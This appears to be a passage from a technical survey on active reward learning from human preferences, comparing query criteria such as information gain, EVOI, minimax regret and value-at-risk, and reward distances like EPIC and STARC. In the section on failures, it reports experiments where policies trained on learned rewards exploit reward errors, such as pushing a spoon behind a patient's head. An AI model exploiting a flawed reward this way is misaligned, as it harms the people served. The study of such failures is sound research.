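Suppose a robot will choose one food for a person, and three reward functions are still possible. Under the first (probability 40%), the person likes apples best, then corn, then pears. Under the second (40%), the order is apples, pears, corn. Under the third (20%), it is corn, apples, pears. The person answers without error. The table gives the information gain of two queries, then their scores under two choices of f. The first choice sets f to 1 only if r and r′ are identical. The second choice also sets f to 1 when r and r′ are the first two rewards, because both lead the robot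 to choose the apple.

| Query | Information gain | Score, all rewards different | Score, first two the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corn or pear? | 0.97 bits | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Apple or corn? | 0.72 bits | 0.60 | 1 |

Treating the first two rewards as equal changes the chosen query. After the person compares the apple with the corn, all the remaining candidates lead to the same pick, so the learner can stop.

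Ellis and colleagues prove that ordinary information gain is a special case of their score. They replace f with the logarithm of r's posterior probability given the answer. The factor P(y | r′) then averages to P(y) and cancels the denominator, so the score becomes minus the entropy that remains after the query, and maximising it is the same as maximising information gain. But this f isn't really a measure of similarity, since it doesn't depend on r′ and changes with each answer.

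The method looks only one query ahead. It achieves at least 63% of the best possible improvement if, among other conditions, no query becomes more valuable after others have been asked. This condition rules out queries that are useful only together. Ellis and colleagues note that the usual scores in this field don't meet it, and they don't show that theirs do.

### What counts as the same reward

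Ellis and colleagues tested three measures. The first takes a list of comparisons from the setting where the robot will work and adds up the log-probability that each reward function gives to the other's preferred options. Part of this total reflects only how decisive each reward function is. That part has the same average whatever the learner asks, so it doesn't affect the choice of query. The rest is a penalty for each comparison on which the two reward functions disagree, equal to β times the sum of their gaps in return. If one scores the apple 3 points above the corn and the other scores the corn 1 point above the apple, the penalty is 4β. Disagreements about near-ties therefore add little to the penalty, and it is zero if the two reward functions agree on every listed comparison, even if they differ elsewhere.

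The second measure is minus the EPIC distance, which Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, designed to compare rewards without training a policy. It first removes potential shaping, the added terms that cancel over a run. For a step from state s to s′ by action a, the adjusted reward is:

C(r)(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + E[γr(s′, A, S′) − r(s, A, S′) − γr(S, A, S′)]

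Here S, S′ and A are random states and actions. Raising the potential of s by one point lowers both r(s, a, s′) and the average of r(s, A, S′) by one point. The formula subtracts the second from the first, so the change disappears. The distance then depends on the correlation between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen mix of steps, the coverage distribution:

EPIC distance = √[(1 − correlation) / 2]

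The EPIC distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposites. It doesn't depend on shaping or scale, so multiplying every reward by ten leaves it unchanged, although people would then make fewer mistakes under the Bradley-Terry model. It also doesn't depend on the rewards for transitions that appear in neither the coverage distribution nor the random draws.

For the third measure, the designer lists some runs of behaviour. Each of the two reward functions being compared gives every run a weight proportional to exp(return), and the measure is minus the distance between the two lists of weights. Adding a constant to every return doesn't change the measure, and the order of bad runs barely affects it. If three runs have returns of 5, 0 and −5, swapping the last two returns moves the weights by only 0.009, out of a largest possible distance of 1.41.

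A designer who knows how the environment works can use a sharper measure than EPIC. In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) define distances that are zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies the same way in a given environment. They prove that a small distance is necessary and sufficient for low worst-case regret, relative to the range of returns available. EPIC lacks this guarantee. They also compared 49,152 pairs of reward functions in random environments with 32 states, and found that the correlation with regret was 0.856 for a STARC distance and 0.778 for EPIC.

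The extra accuracy depends on the environment staying the same. If two reward functions differ only in how they divide the same average reward among an action's possible outcomes, the STARC distance between them is zero. The EPIC distance is generally nonzero, which is safer if the probabilities of those outcomes might change.

Both distances are hard to compute in large environments. According to *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025), computing EPIC exactly requires the reward of every possible step, so researchers estimate it from samples. When Skalse and colleagues estimated a STARC distance for a simulated robot arm, the estimate put two equivalent rewards about 0.9 apart instead of 0, though the estimates still ranked the other rewards correctly.

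### Tests on simulated preferences

Ellis and colleagues compared their method with information gain on three tasks. In each, they had the learner ask about one setting and evaluated the learned reward in another.

In the first task, which was synthetic, each option had 15 features and the reward was a weighted sum of them. In the source setting, every feature followed a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. In the target, ten of the features were almost exactly +1 or −1, with equal probability. Over 50 runs, the comparison and run-weighting measures both led to better learned rewards than information gain, and each did best when judged by its own standard. The researchers left out EPIC because it needs the reward of individual steps.

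In the second task, the learner had to find out which of 20 positions a patient wanted a spoon in. It asked about the movements of a Sawyer robot arm, but the reward was for a different robot, a Jaco arm. Over 100 runs, all three measures beat information gain by every standard used.

The third task was about writing quality. The learner's queries used comments from a forum for veterinary questions, and the researchers then tested the learned reward on a philosophy forum. They described each comment by 11 numbers for sentiment, readability and relevance. Over 50 runs, both alternative measures again beat information gain. The comparison measure also beat the run-weighting measure by the run-weighting measure's own standard. Ellis and colleagues suggest this may be because queries were chosen by looking only one query ahead.

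The paper's introduction gives the improvement as "up to 85%" without specifying the task, measure or number of queries. The results appear only as curves, so the 85% can't be read as a saving in queries or a fall in regret.

The tests leave other doubts about the size of the benefit. All the answers were simulated, even on the forum task, where the "views on writing quality" were random weights. The researchers scored the learned rewards but didn't train policies on them. Their method also used information about the target setting that the information-gain learner didn't have, which probably explains some of the improvement. A version of information gain aimed at answers in the target setting might have closed part of the gap.

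The method needs a posterior over reward functions, which is hard to maintain for a large neural network, and Ellis and colleagues left the extension to such networks for future work. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) offers a way to maintain one but still chooses queries by information gain. The paper compares three scores for choosing queries, none of which is a similarity measure of the kind Ellis and colleagues propose. Only information gain did at least as well as random queries with all five learning methods.

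For language models, Zhao and Jun suggest that future work develop a query score that directly targets the final goal of training. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) takes a step towards this because it measures errors in the reward by their effect on the resulting policy. It also identifies a danger in replacing human judges with a language model, whose errors may balance out over a typical set of comparisons but not over the ones the learner selects. For example, a judge might favour long answers on one topic and short answers on another. If the learner asks mostly about the first topic, its reward will favour long answers.

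### One formula for the different positions

A definition of uncertainty from the statistician Morris DeGroot's work in 1962 makes it easier to see what the positions disagree about. Neiswanger, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizing Bayesian Optimization with Decision-theoretic Entropies*, apply it to the search for the best input to an unknown function. Suppose the learner must eventually take some action a, with a loss ℓ(r, a) that depends on the true reward. Its uncertainty is the smallest loss it can expect:

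U = min over a of E[ℓ(r, a)]

The value of a query is the expected fall in U.

If the action is to report a probability for every reward function, and the loss is the negative log of the probability given to the true one, the best report is the learner's posterior. The expected loss is then the posterior's entropy, so the fall in U is information gain. If the action is to choose a policy, and the loss is the negative of its return, then U is −max E[G(π)] and the fall in U is the expected value of information (EVOI). Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found the same link for assistants that ask clarifying questions.

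| Final action | Loss | Value of a query |
|---|---|---|
| Report probabilities for all reward functions | −log of the probability given to the true one | Information gain about the reward |
| Report probabilities for which policy is best | −log of the probability given to the best one | Information gain about the best policy |
| Choose one policy | −return | EVOI |
| Choose a policy for each named setting | −return, averaged over the settings | Average EVOI over the settings |

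Conversely, *Changes in Utility as Information* states that every suitably regular convex value function arises from some decision problem. Anyone who chooses queries by a measure based on such a function is therefore choosing them for some decision problem, even if they had none in mind. The formula does not cover minimax regret, because minimax regret uses the worst case instead of an expectation.

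Ellis and colleagues use a score that differs slightly from the last row of the table. It measures how well a randomly drawn reward function would do, whereas U assumes the learner takes its best available action. In the example with three candidates, asking "corn or pear?" raises the score from 0.68 to 0.73. But the robot would take the apple whatever the answer, so the query's EVOI is zero.

The dispute is therefore about which actions and losses to declare. Bajgar and colleagues acknowledge this by offering one criterion for learning the reward and another for finding a good policy. Information gain about the reward is a reasonable choice when nobody knows what the reward will be used for. If the designer can name the likely uses, averaging over them seems a better default, as long as the list is right.

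### When the list of settings is wrong

In the example, "apple or corn?" was enough because the designer expected all three foods to be available. Suppose the designer also lists a setting without apples and defines f as the share of settings in which two reward functions lead to the same choice. The first two reward functions now agree in only one of the two settings. The score of "apple or corn?" falls to 0.80 and the score of "corn or pear?" rises to 0.87, so the learner asks that question first. If the designer forgot this setting, the learner would stop after one question and, when apples ran out, would have an even chance of picking the wrong food for an apple lover.

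Gleave and colleagues built a reward function to show how a poor choice of coverage can mislead. A simulated object has to move around a wall to reach a goal. Their "Mirage" reward matches the true reward almost everywhere but pays more near a false goal on the other side of the wall. They compared it with a reward learned from preferences:

| Reward | EPIC distance, random movement | EPIC distance, expert movement | EPIC distance, both mixed | Return of trained policy |
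|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | −5.2 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

Random movement rarely reaches the false goal, and an expert has no reason to go there. With coverage from either one alone, the Mirage reward looks better than the learned reward, even though the Mirage reward produces a far worse policy. Only the mixture of the two reveals the problem, because it often gets around the wall and then strays from the goal.

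Listing everything isn't a free solution. Gleave and colleagues prove that the regret from using reward r₂ when the true reward is r₁ is at most:

16 · K · ‖r₁‖ · (EPIC distance) / (1 − γ)

Here ‖r₁‖ is the overall size of the true rewards. K must be large enough that, for every step, K times the step's coverage is at least the probability that either reward's best policy takes that step at any given time. If the coverage leaves out a step that one of these policies takes, no K is large enough and the guarantee does not hold. Spreading the coverage evenly over all steps avoids this, but K can then be as high as the number of actions times the square of the number of states, which is 50,000 for 100 states and five actions. Gleave and colleagues recommend broad coverage of plausible steps, but the designer must still judge which steps are plausible.

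### Choosing the settings in which people answer

A learner can also change the settings in which it observes people. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let it move obstacles or select a simulator before each demonstration. For every available environment, it finds the policy with the lowest expected regret under the posterior. It then requests a demonstration in the environment where even this policy has the highest expected regret:

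max over environments of min over π of E[regret of π]

In terms of the common formula, the learner chooses the environment where it is most uncertain about what to do. If that maximum uncertainty reaches zero, the average reward function gives an optimal policy in every environment on the list. The rule measures how much the learner could lose, but not how much a demonstration would reduce that loss.

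One test used a maze with three goals and several squares of lava. In a fixed maze, an expert always walks to the nearest goal, so more demonstrations reveal nothing about the other two. By rearranging the obstacles, the learner found all three goals and most of the lava after three mazes, with two demonstrations in each. Placing the obstacles at random worked less well, partly because some of the resulting mazes had no route to any goal.

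The researchers then tested learned rewards in ten new environments per task. Each learner saw 50 demonstrations in total. In the table, a score of 0 matches a random policy and 100 matches an expert.

| Task | Environments chosen by regret | Random environments | One environment | Copying the expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 71 | 53 | 52 | 22 |
| Hopper | 52 | 56 | 34 | −6 |
| HalfCheetah | 35 | 40 | 16 | −14 |
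| Swimmer | 69 | 53 | 44 | 130 |

Choosing environments by regret beat learning in a single environment on every task. In Hopper and HalfCheetah, random environments did about as well, so the improvement there seems to come from using varied environments rather than from choosing them by regret. In Swimmer, changing the environment hardly affected how the robot should move, and copying the expert worked better than learning any reward.

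Kleine Buening and colleagues see it as an advantage that their rule avoids mazes where every goal is blocked, since no policy has much regret there. The later method of Villin and colleagues often selected such mazes because it targets any remaining uncertainty about the reward, not only uncertainty that would lead to bad decisions in the available mazes.

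## What unasked questions cost when conditions change

A learner that asks only about its current choice learns little about the rest of the reward. This does no harm until a distribution shift, when the learner acts in conditions different from those in which it asked. Its new decision may then depend on a blind spot, a part of the reward that no query tested. In the food puzzle, the pear becomes a blind spot when someone removes the wall in front of it.

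### What the missing pear rating costs

If the learner's beliefs about rewards follow bell curves, one answer lowers its variance for the pear by:

Fall in variance = Cov(pear, answer)² / Var(answer)

Cov is the covariance, which measures how strongly two quantities vary together under the learner's beliefs. If the robot treats tastes as unrelated, the pear has zero covariance with any answer about the apple or the corn, so even a thousand such answers would leave the robot's belief about the pear unchanged.

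Suppose the wall is gone and the robot can bring back either the pear or some corn, which it knows is worth 1 point. Unlike in the original puzzle, people can dislike a food, and the robot's prior for the pear has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. The robot takes the corn because its 1 point is more than the pear's expected 0. There is a 31% chance that the pear is worth more than the corn, and in those cases the robot loses 1.28 points on average. The expected loss from not having asked is therefore about 0.40 points.

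For a prior with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the expected loss is:

σ · φ(1/σ) − [1 − Φ(1/σ)]

Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ is the area to the left of a point under it.

| Standard deviation of the prior | Chance that the pear beats the corn | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | 0.004 |
| 1 | 16% | 0.08 |
| 2 | 31% | 0.40 |
| 4 | 40% | 1.15 |
| 8 | 45% | 2.72 |

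The loss is negligible when the robot's prior over the value of pears is narrow. When the prior is wide, each extra point of standard deviation adds about 0.4 points to the loss.

The expected loss from not asking about an item is smaller when its value is correlated with that of an item already rated. If the values of apples and pears have a correlation of 0.8, an error-free rating of the apple cuts the standard deviation of the pear's value from 2 to 1.2. The expected loss from not asking about the pear then falls from 0.40 to 0.14 points.

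The loss disappears if the robot can ask for a rating after the wall is removed and before it chooses. It then loses only the points deducted for one question, so asking is worthwhile if the deduction is below 0.40 points. Waiting is also better than asking in advance, because an early question uses points even if the wall stays. If there is a 10% chance that someone will remove the wall, an early rating is worth only 0.04 points on average. Skipping a question therefore loses points mainly when nobody can answer later, or when the robot cannot tell that it should ask.

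### How learned rewards do in new scenarios

Lindner and colleagues concede that their method may not suit rewards meant to generalise, and they suggest that future versions aim for good policies over a range of environments. They did not test how much worse their method performs when the environment changes.

Wilde and colleagues tested whether a learner's error in one scenario predicts its error in another. Path error is how much worse the learned path is than the best path, judged by the user's true weights. Weight error depends on the angle between the learned weights and the true ones. They generated 40 simulated users and 200 estimates of each user's weights, and computed the path each estimate would produce in the original driving scene and in five new ones, where the other car started from a different position.

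Path error in the original scene correlated with path error in the new scenes at 0.92, while weight error correlated at only 0.28. With more features, the correlations were 0.80 and 0.27. In the navigation task, where most weights belonged to particular areas of a map, neither measure predicted anything about trips with other start and goal points.

The driving results support judging a learner by its behaviour, since estimates that produced good driving in one scene usually did so in the others, even if their weights were wrong. But the new scenes were similar to the old one, and every drive involves speed, heading, lane position and distance from the other car, so one good drive tests all of these weights at once. In the navigation task, a trip gives no information about areas that no sensible route would cross, just as the robot's first meal gives none about the pear.

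The results also give some support to learning the whole reward. Estimates with a weight error below 0.01 produced the best path in every driving scene. Weight error was a poor guide only for less accurate estimates, the kind a learner usually has after a few questions. The test compared two measures of error, not two ways of choosing questions.

*Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (Tung, Hayes and Roncone, 2025) came closer to testing the choice of questions. Its delivery robot learns how a person weighs things such as terrain and travel time. The robot samples reward functions from its posterior, computes the best route for each, and asks the person to compare the two routes that would reveal the most about the weights. The full method also redraws the map before computing the routes, for example by replacing grass with gravel. Tung, Hayes and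 Roncone tested it with ten simulated users on maps the robot had not seen while learning.

| Routes the robot could ask about | Return lost on new grid maps | Return lost on new street maps |
|---|---|---|
| Random routes on one map | 4.4% | 0.3% |
| Routes of the current policy, on one map | 6.3% | 0.6% |
| Best routes for sampled rewards, on one map | 4.5% | 1.7% |
| Routes of the current policy, on imagined maps | 4.8% | 3.5% |
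| Best routes for sampled rewards, on imagined maps | 0.7% | 0.01% |

When the robot compared the best routes for sampled rewards, asking about imagined maps cut the loss on new grid maps from 4.5% to 0.7%. When it asked about its current policy's routes, imagined maps cut the loss on grid maps only from 6.3% to 4.8% and raised the loss on street maps from 0.6% to 3.5%. The results varied widely between runs, and the full method's advantage was statistically significant only on the grid maps. All five versions aimed to learn the weights, so the table shows the loss from asking in a single environment, not the loss from asking only decision-relevant questions.

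### Failures that better questions might not prevent

A learned reward can also fail in new conditions for reasons unrelated to the learner's choice of questions. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks to predict preferences between runs of simulated robots. They then trained one policy on each learned reward and another on the true reward.

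| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success rate, learned reward | Success rate, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

The learned rewards predicted preferences well but often produced bad behaviour. In the feeding task, the spoon nearly always approached the patient's mouth from the front. Moving the spoon forward therefore nearly always brought it closer to the mouth in the data, and the network learned to reward forward movement. The trained robot then pushed the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head. In the reaching task, the arm folded up and spun. All three learned rewards gave these policies higher scores than the policies that did the task properly.

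The 52,326 training comparisons covered every possible pair of the 324 runs, so a poor choice of questions can't explain these results. The feeding data lacked enough runs in which the spoon went behind the head.

The usual remedy for distribution shift is to ask about what the current policy does. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026), a theoretical study of language model training, supports this. It treats the gap between the reward model's training data and the policy's outputs as a source of error, which developers can reduce by collecting preferences on outputs closer to the policy's. Decision-relevant questions help here because the policy itself causes the shift.

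However, Tien and colleagues found in a preliminary test that this was not enough. In each round, they added runs from the latest policy, compared them with the existing runs and with one another, and retrained both the reward and the policy. After 50 rounds, the reward still predicted preferences accurately, but the policy performed badly.

More data helped in some tasks. Success in the feeding task rose from 6% with 780 comparisons to 60% with 52,326, but success in the scratching task never rose above about 1%. Removing inputs that had no effect on the true reward, such as the arm's joint angles and speeds, greatly improved performance in the reaching task. These results suggest that much of the problem came from what the networks learned from the answers.

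A learned reward with a low average error can still lead to a large loss, because training a policy on it changes how often each state is visited. Suppose one state makes up a thousandth of the training data and the learned reward overrates it by 50 points. This adds only 0.05 points to the average error. But a policy trained on that reward may visit the state on every run, and could lose up to 50 points each time.

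Tien and colleagues observed a similar reversal when they added mistakes to the simulated answers in the feeding task. On the training data, the reward learned from flawed answers was closer to the true reward by EPIC distance than the one learned from perfect answers (0.136 against 0.165), but it was further away on the states that came up during policy training (0.164 against 0.130). A developer who checked only the training data would have picked the worse reward.

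One way to separate these failures from blind spots is to check whether a learner that asked every available question would have avoided them. A single rating would have established the pear's value. The feeding robot needed different runs to ask about, and perhaps a different model.

The two kinds of failure can also differ in whether the learner's output reveals its uncertainty. A posterior represents the learner's uncertainty about the pear, but a neural network trained to give a single score may provide no such warning. *GIFT* (2026), which studies robots that encounter new objects and layouts, notes that a learned reward can give arbitrary or misleading values to states that training did not cover.

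### Options that never become contenders

A blind spot can also exist when conditions stay the same. Information Directed Reward Learning limits its queries to candidate policies drawn from the posterior. If the posterior wrongly gives an option a low value, that option will rarely become a candidate, so the learner may never make the query that would correct the mistake.

Suppose the pear was within reach all along, but the robot's prior for the pear's value has a mean of −5 and a standard deviation of 2. The corn is still worth 1. The robot calculates that the pear has a 0.13% chance of being better than the corn, and that never asking about it loses 0.0008 points on average. If the prior is accurate, the robot is right to ignore the pear.

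But suppose the prior is too narrow, and people's values for pears really have a standard deviation of 5. About 12% of people would then prefer the pear, and the average loss would be 0.28 points, more than 350 times the robot's estimate. The robot would almost never ask about the pear, so it would get little evidence that its prior was wrong.

The robot tends to correct its overestimates. If it wrongly thinks the pear is wonderful, it asks about the pear as a contender, and the answer lowers its estimate. The same asymmetry applies to errors in people's answers. If someone accidentally gives a favourite food a terrible rating and the robot trusts it, the robot may rule the food out before asking about it again.

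Expected value of information has the same weakness because it relies on the same prior. Minimax regret is less vulnerable because it uses no prior, though a mistaken answer can still rule out the true value. A robot that tries to reduce its uncertainty about every reward would also ask about the pear eventually. When its beliefs are bell curves, how much it learns from a rating depends on how uncertain it is about the food, not on how good it expects the food to be.

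### Keeping the uncertainty and asking again

Many methods finish by computing a policy from the average reward function. If the robot saves only that average, it can't distinguish a pear that nobody rated from a pear that the person rated at 0. Saving the full posterior preserves the difference.

The robot would still take the corn if it had to choose immediately, but it could now calculate that a pear rating is worth 0.40 points for the new decision and ask for one. Developers who can't maintain a posterior over a large neural network could at least keep the questions and answers, so they could see what nobody had asked about.

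*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of a question that has no value for the current decision but matters later. Alice is designing a reward function for an assistant that buys flights. She would pay $5 extra to avoid a layover and $3 extra to avoid an overnight flight. In the training example, the best choice is a $7 nonstop flight. Alice adjusts the weights for price and layovers until the assistant picks it, and never notices that she forgot to penalise overnight flights. The assistant later buys a cheap overnight flight that she doesn't want.

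Their method would have asked Alice to choose between two reward functions, one leading to a $6 overnight flight and the other to an $8 daytime flight. The $7 flight is better than both, so her answer could not change the training decision, and the question would have an expected value of information of zero. But her answer would show that she cares whether a flight is overnight, which the assistant needs to know later.

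The researchers tested this method with simulated designers and 100 new environments per experiment. They compared it with a method in which the designer picks the best reward function from the full set. After as few as five questions, the method with small sets had lower regret in the new environments, even when it chose those sets at random. Choosing the questions by information gain about the true reward improved the results further. The method still can't learn the weight of a feature that never appears in training.

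A learner can also look for blind spots before anyone starts using it. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021), the designer first writes a reward function that works in a few environments. The robot treats this function as evidence about the true reward and proposes the environment in which the designer's next revision should be most informative. The designer revises the function to suit that environment, and the process repeats. In a simplified driving task, this method improved the car's behaviour in unseen environments faster than other ways of proposing environments. The designer can also write a separate reward for each environment, which *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) found less burdensome than writing one reward for all of them.

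This moves the questions to when the designer is available, but the robot can propose only environments from its development set. He and Dragan warn that if real conditions are drastically different, the robot may still fail in ways nobody anticipated. Asking again after deployment avoids that limit but requires someone who can answer in time. A car approaching an unfamiliar obstacle can't wait for an answer, though a robot choosing food usually can. Zilberstein and colleagues avoid the need to ask again by eliciting preferences over hypothetical outcomes from the start.

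### Caution where nobody has asked

If nobody can answer, the learner can avoid options whose value it doesn't know. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, developed this idea for rewards that a designer writes by hand. Their robot assumes that the designer chose the written reward because it leads to good behaviour in the training environment:

P(designer writes w′ | true reward w) ∝ exp(β · E[return under w of the behaviour that w′ produces in training])

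Here β measures how good the designer is at choosing rewards. Two candidate rewards that explain the designer's choice equally well keep their relative prior probabilities, even if one is exactly what the designer wrote.

"Inverse Reward Design" describes a robot that crosses dirt and grass to reach a target. The training map has no lava, so the designer gives lava no penalty. A robot that takes the written reward literally will drive through lava if that is the shortest route. Under inverse reward design, the robot recognises that any penalty for lava would have produced the same behaviour in training, so it remains uncertain what the penalty should be. It then draws a set of reward functions from its posterior and chooses the path with the best worst-case return. In simple tests where the robot could identify each type of terrain, it reliably avoided the lava. It did less well when it had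 to rely on a classifier trained only on the terrains in the training map.

A technical problem with worst-case planning is that adding a constant to one candidate reward function can change the robot's choice, even though it doesn't change anyone's preferences. Suppose the robot is choosing between actions A and B and has two candidate reward functions.

| | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
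| First candidate | 5 | 3 |
| Second candidate | 1 | 2 |
| Second candidate with 10 added | 11 | 12 |

With the original numbers, the worst cases are 1 for A and 2 for B, so the robot chooses B. Adding 10 to the second candidate changes the worst cases to 5 for A and 3 for B, so the robot chooses A. The robot therefore needs a reference point for comparing rewards. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three and got the best results by setting the average value of the training behaviour to zero, but they expect the best choice to vary between situations. Minimax regret avoids this problem because it compares two actions under the same reward, so the constant cancels.

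Caution can also reduce the average return. Suppose the robot expects the pear to be worth 2 points instead of 0, with the same standard deviation of 2, and the corn is still worth 1. A robot that maximises its average return takes the pear and has an expected regret of 0.40 points, while one that plans for the worst case takes the corn and has an expected regret of 1.40. The cautious robot gives up a point on average to avoid the risk of a very bad pear. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as well as lava, and suggest using the posterior to ask follow-up questions. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) combines cautious planning with repeated questions.

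It can also be hard to recognise when caution is needed. Tien and colleagues trained a second network to detect behaviour unlike the training data, and penalised the policy for it. None of the four penalty strengths they tried helped. The policy seems to have exploited errors in the second network as well as in the learned reward.

### Reserving some questions

The learner could also reserve a fixed share of its questions for topics outside the current decision. Reserving 10% of the total means asking about 11% more questions than the current decision needs. That is a modest increase, but the learner may not gain much from it. With 1,000 untested rewards and ten spare questions, it can rate only 1% of them. The reserve is more useful when there are few untested rewards, or when tastes are related so that each answer reveals something about many others.

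If people will be available later, asking again usually takes fewer questions than keeping a reserve, because the learner asks only what a new decision needs. But deciding when to ask again depends on the learner's estimate of its own uncertainty, which may be wrong. Reserved questions can reveal this error if the learner chooses them regardless of how useful it predicts they will be. In the example with the narrow prior, the robot's prior for the pear's value had a mean of −5 and a standard deviation of 2. A single rating of 8 would be 6.5 standard deviations above that mean, and should lower the robot's confidence in its other priors too.

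The method of Villin and colleagues starts similarly, with a warm-up that cycles through all the available environments. It needs the warm-up because it later uses its reward estimate to choose the most informative environments, and a poor estimate could make it choose the wrong ones. Their proof requires a long warm-up, but a much shorter one worked well in their experiments. The method matched the rewards learned by other approaches with up to five times fewer demonstrations. However, all of this broad sampling happens at the start, so the results don't show how many questions a learner should save for later.

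## Whether rare and severe outcomes get asked about

Questions about safety often concern very rare events. Selecting questions by decision relevance can favour these because it weights each question by what is at stake. But it can also lead a learner to skip them if its current plans already avoid the danger or its prior gives the danger zero probability.

Suppose a robot can take a safe route or a shortcut that gains 5 points. The shortcut also has a 0.1% chance of losing 1,000 points, and the robot's owner knows whether it would. If the robot doesn't ask, the shortcut is worth 5 − 1 = 4 points on average, so the robot takes it. If it asks, it takes the shortcut only when the owner rules out the loss, and it gains 4.995 points on average. The difference, 0.995 points, is the expected value of information (EVOI).

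Asking about the shortcut yields only 0.011 bits of information, because the robot is already almost certain of the answer. A question with two equally likely answers yields one bit, about 88 times as much, even if it is only about the colour of a cup. A learner that maximises information gain about the reward would therefore ask about the cup first. The shortcut question has an expected value of information (EVOI) of 0.995 points, so a learner that maximises EVOI would ask it before any question worth less.

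This result depends on the robot putting the probability of the loss at 0.1%. As long as the robot would take the shortcut without asking, the EVOI is 995 times that probability. It falls to 0.001 points if the robot puts the probability at one in a million, and to zero if the robot thinks the loss is impossible, however large the loss would be. If each question loses the robot 0.1 points, a robot that wrongly estimates the chance at one in 100,000 will not ask. It would be unlikely to learn from experience that its estimate was wrong, since 999 robots in 1,000 would take the shortcut and lose nothing.

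The owner also has to be reliable. If the owner is right 80% of the time, a warning raises the probability of the loss only from 0.1% to 0.4%. The average loss is then 4 points, still less than the gain of 5, so the robot would ignore the warning and the question has no value. If the owner is right 99% of the time, the EVOI is 0.94.

A question about a danger that the robot already avoids has no value either. Suppose a third route gains 6 points without any risk. The robot will take it whatever the owner would say about the shortcut, so it doesn't ask. If the third route later closes when nobody can answer, the robot will take the shortcut and run the risk.

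### Querying by value-at-risk

A learner can consider how much it would lose in a bad case instead of averaging over all cases. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* does this with value-at-risk, a measure from finance. Its method, ActiveVaR, requests demonstrations where regret at a percentile such as the 95th is highest. It estimates this regret from reward functions drawn from its posterior, and stops asking once the estimate is below a chosen limit in every state.

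In simulated grids with 48 features, ActiveVaR reduced the policy's loss faster than a rule based on uncertainty about the person's actions. In another grid test, asking random questions took 3.45 times as many demonstrations as ActiveVaR to bring the worst loss from any starting state below 0.01. In a driving simulator, the learner asked more about rare situations as it received more demonstrations. When a robot learned from artificial demonstrations where to place a vase or a spoon on a cluttered table, the 95% figure was an accurate upper limit on the largest error in the tests.

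A state's score can include losses from later mistakes, so Bajgar and colleagues suggest counting only the loss from the choice in that state. In their example of two choices in a row, the first could then lose 4 points and the second 20, so the learner would correctly ask about the second. They still call ActiveVaR "a strong option".

Its choice of percentile is a bigger problem for rare dangers. The table compares four criteria in the shortcut example, with minimax regret calculated for a robot that must pick one of the two routes.

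| Chance of the loss | Route without asking, by average return | Information gain (bits) | EVOI | 95% value-at-risk of that route's regret | Fall in minimax regret from asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Safe | 0.47 | 4.5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.1% | Shortcut | 0.011 | 0.995 | 0 | 5 |
| One in a million | Shortcut | 0.00002 | 0.001 | 0 | 5 |

When the chance of the loss is 0.1%, value-at-risk is zero because the shortcut causes no regret in 99.9% of cases. It would still be zero if the loss were a million points. A percentile of 99.95 would include the loss, but the learner has to estimate that percentile from samples. If it draws 1,000 reward functions, there is a 37% chance that none of them contains the loss. Conditional value-at-risk, the average of the worst 5% of cases, is more sensitive. It is 19.9 points for the shortcut, but estimating it from samples has the same problem.

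Sampling can also prevent Information Directed Reward Learning from generating queries about the danger, because the method queries only differences between its candidate policies. With the usual five draws, the safe route has only a 0.5% chance of becoming a candidate.

Minimax regret ignores probabilities, so it gives the question the same value in every row. This protects the robot when its estimate of the probability is wrong, as long as its set of possible rewards includes the danger. But if the shortcut had 1,000 separate one-in-a-million dangers, a robot following this criterion would have to rule out every one before taking the shortcut. Under EVOI, a question about any one of these dangers is worth about 0.001 points, so a robot that considers the questions one at a time would probably ask none. A single question about whether anything on the route could go badly wrong would be worth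 about 1 point, provided the owner thinks of every danger.

Expected regret weights each loss by its probability, so it treats a certain loss of 1 point and a 0.1% chance of losing 1,000 points as equally bad. It therefore protects against ruin only if the learner's reward function penalizes ruin heavily enough. Expected regret seems the best starting point for choosing safety questions when the probabilities are trustworthy. A worst-case rule is easier to justify when they are not and the list of dangers is short.

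### Asking permission for side effects

A robot can also avoid relying on probabilities by treating any change it is unsure about as forbidden until someone approves it. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) develops this approach for side effects, meaning changes a robot makes to its surroundings while pursuing a goal. In the paper's example, a robot has to turn off a switch, and the quickest path dirties a carpet, while other paths involve moving a box or opening a door. The robot knows that some features of the room are free to change and others are off limits, and it treats the rest as off limits until the person says otherwise.

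Under this rule, the robot takes the safe route unless the owner approves the shortcut. Asking now raises its average gain from 0 to 4.995 points instead of from 4 to 4.995, so the question is worth five times as much as before. The robot would ask even if it thought the loss was impossible. If it skips a question, it may be slower or less effective, but it won't make a change that nobody approved.

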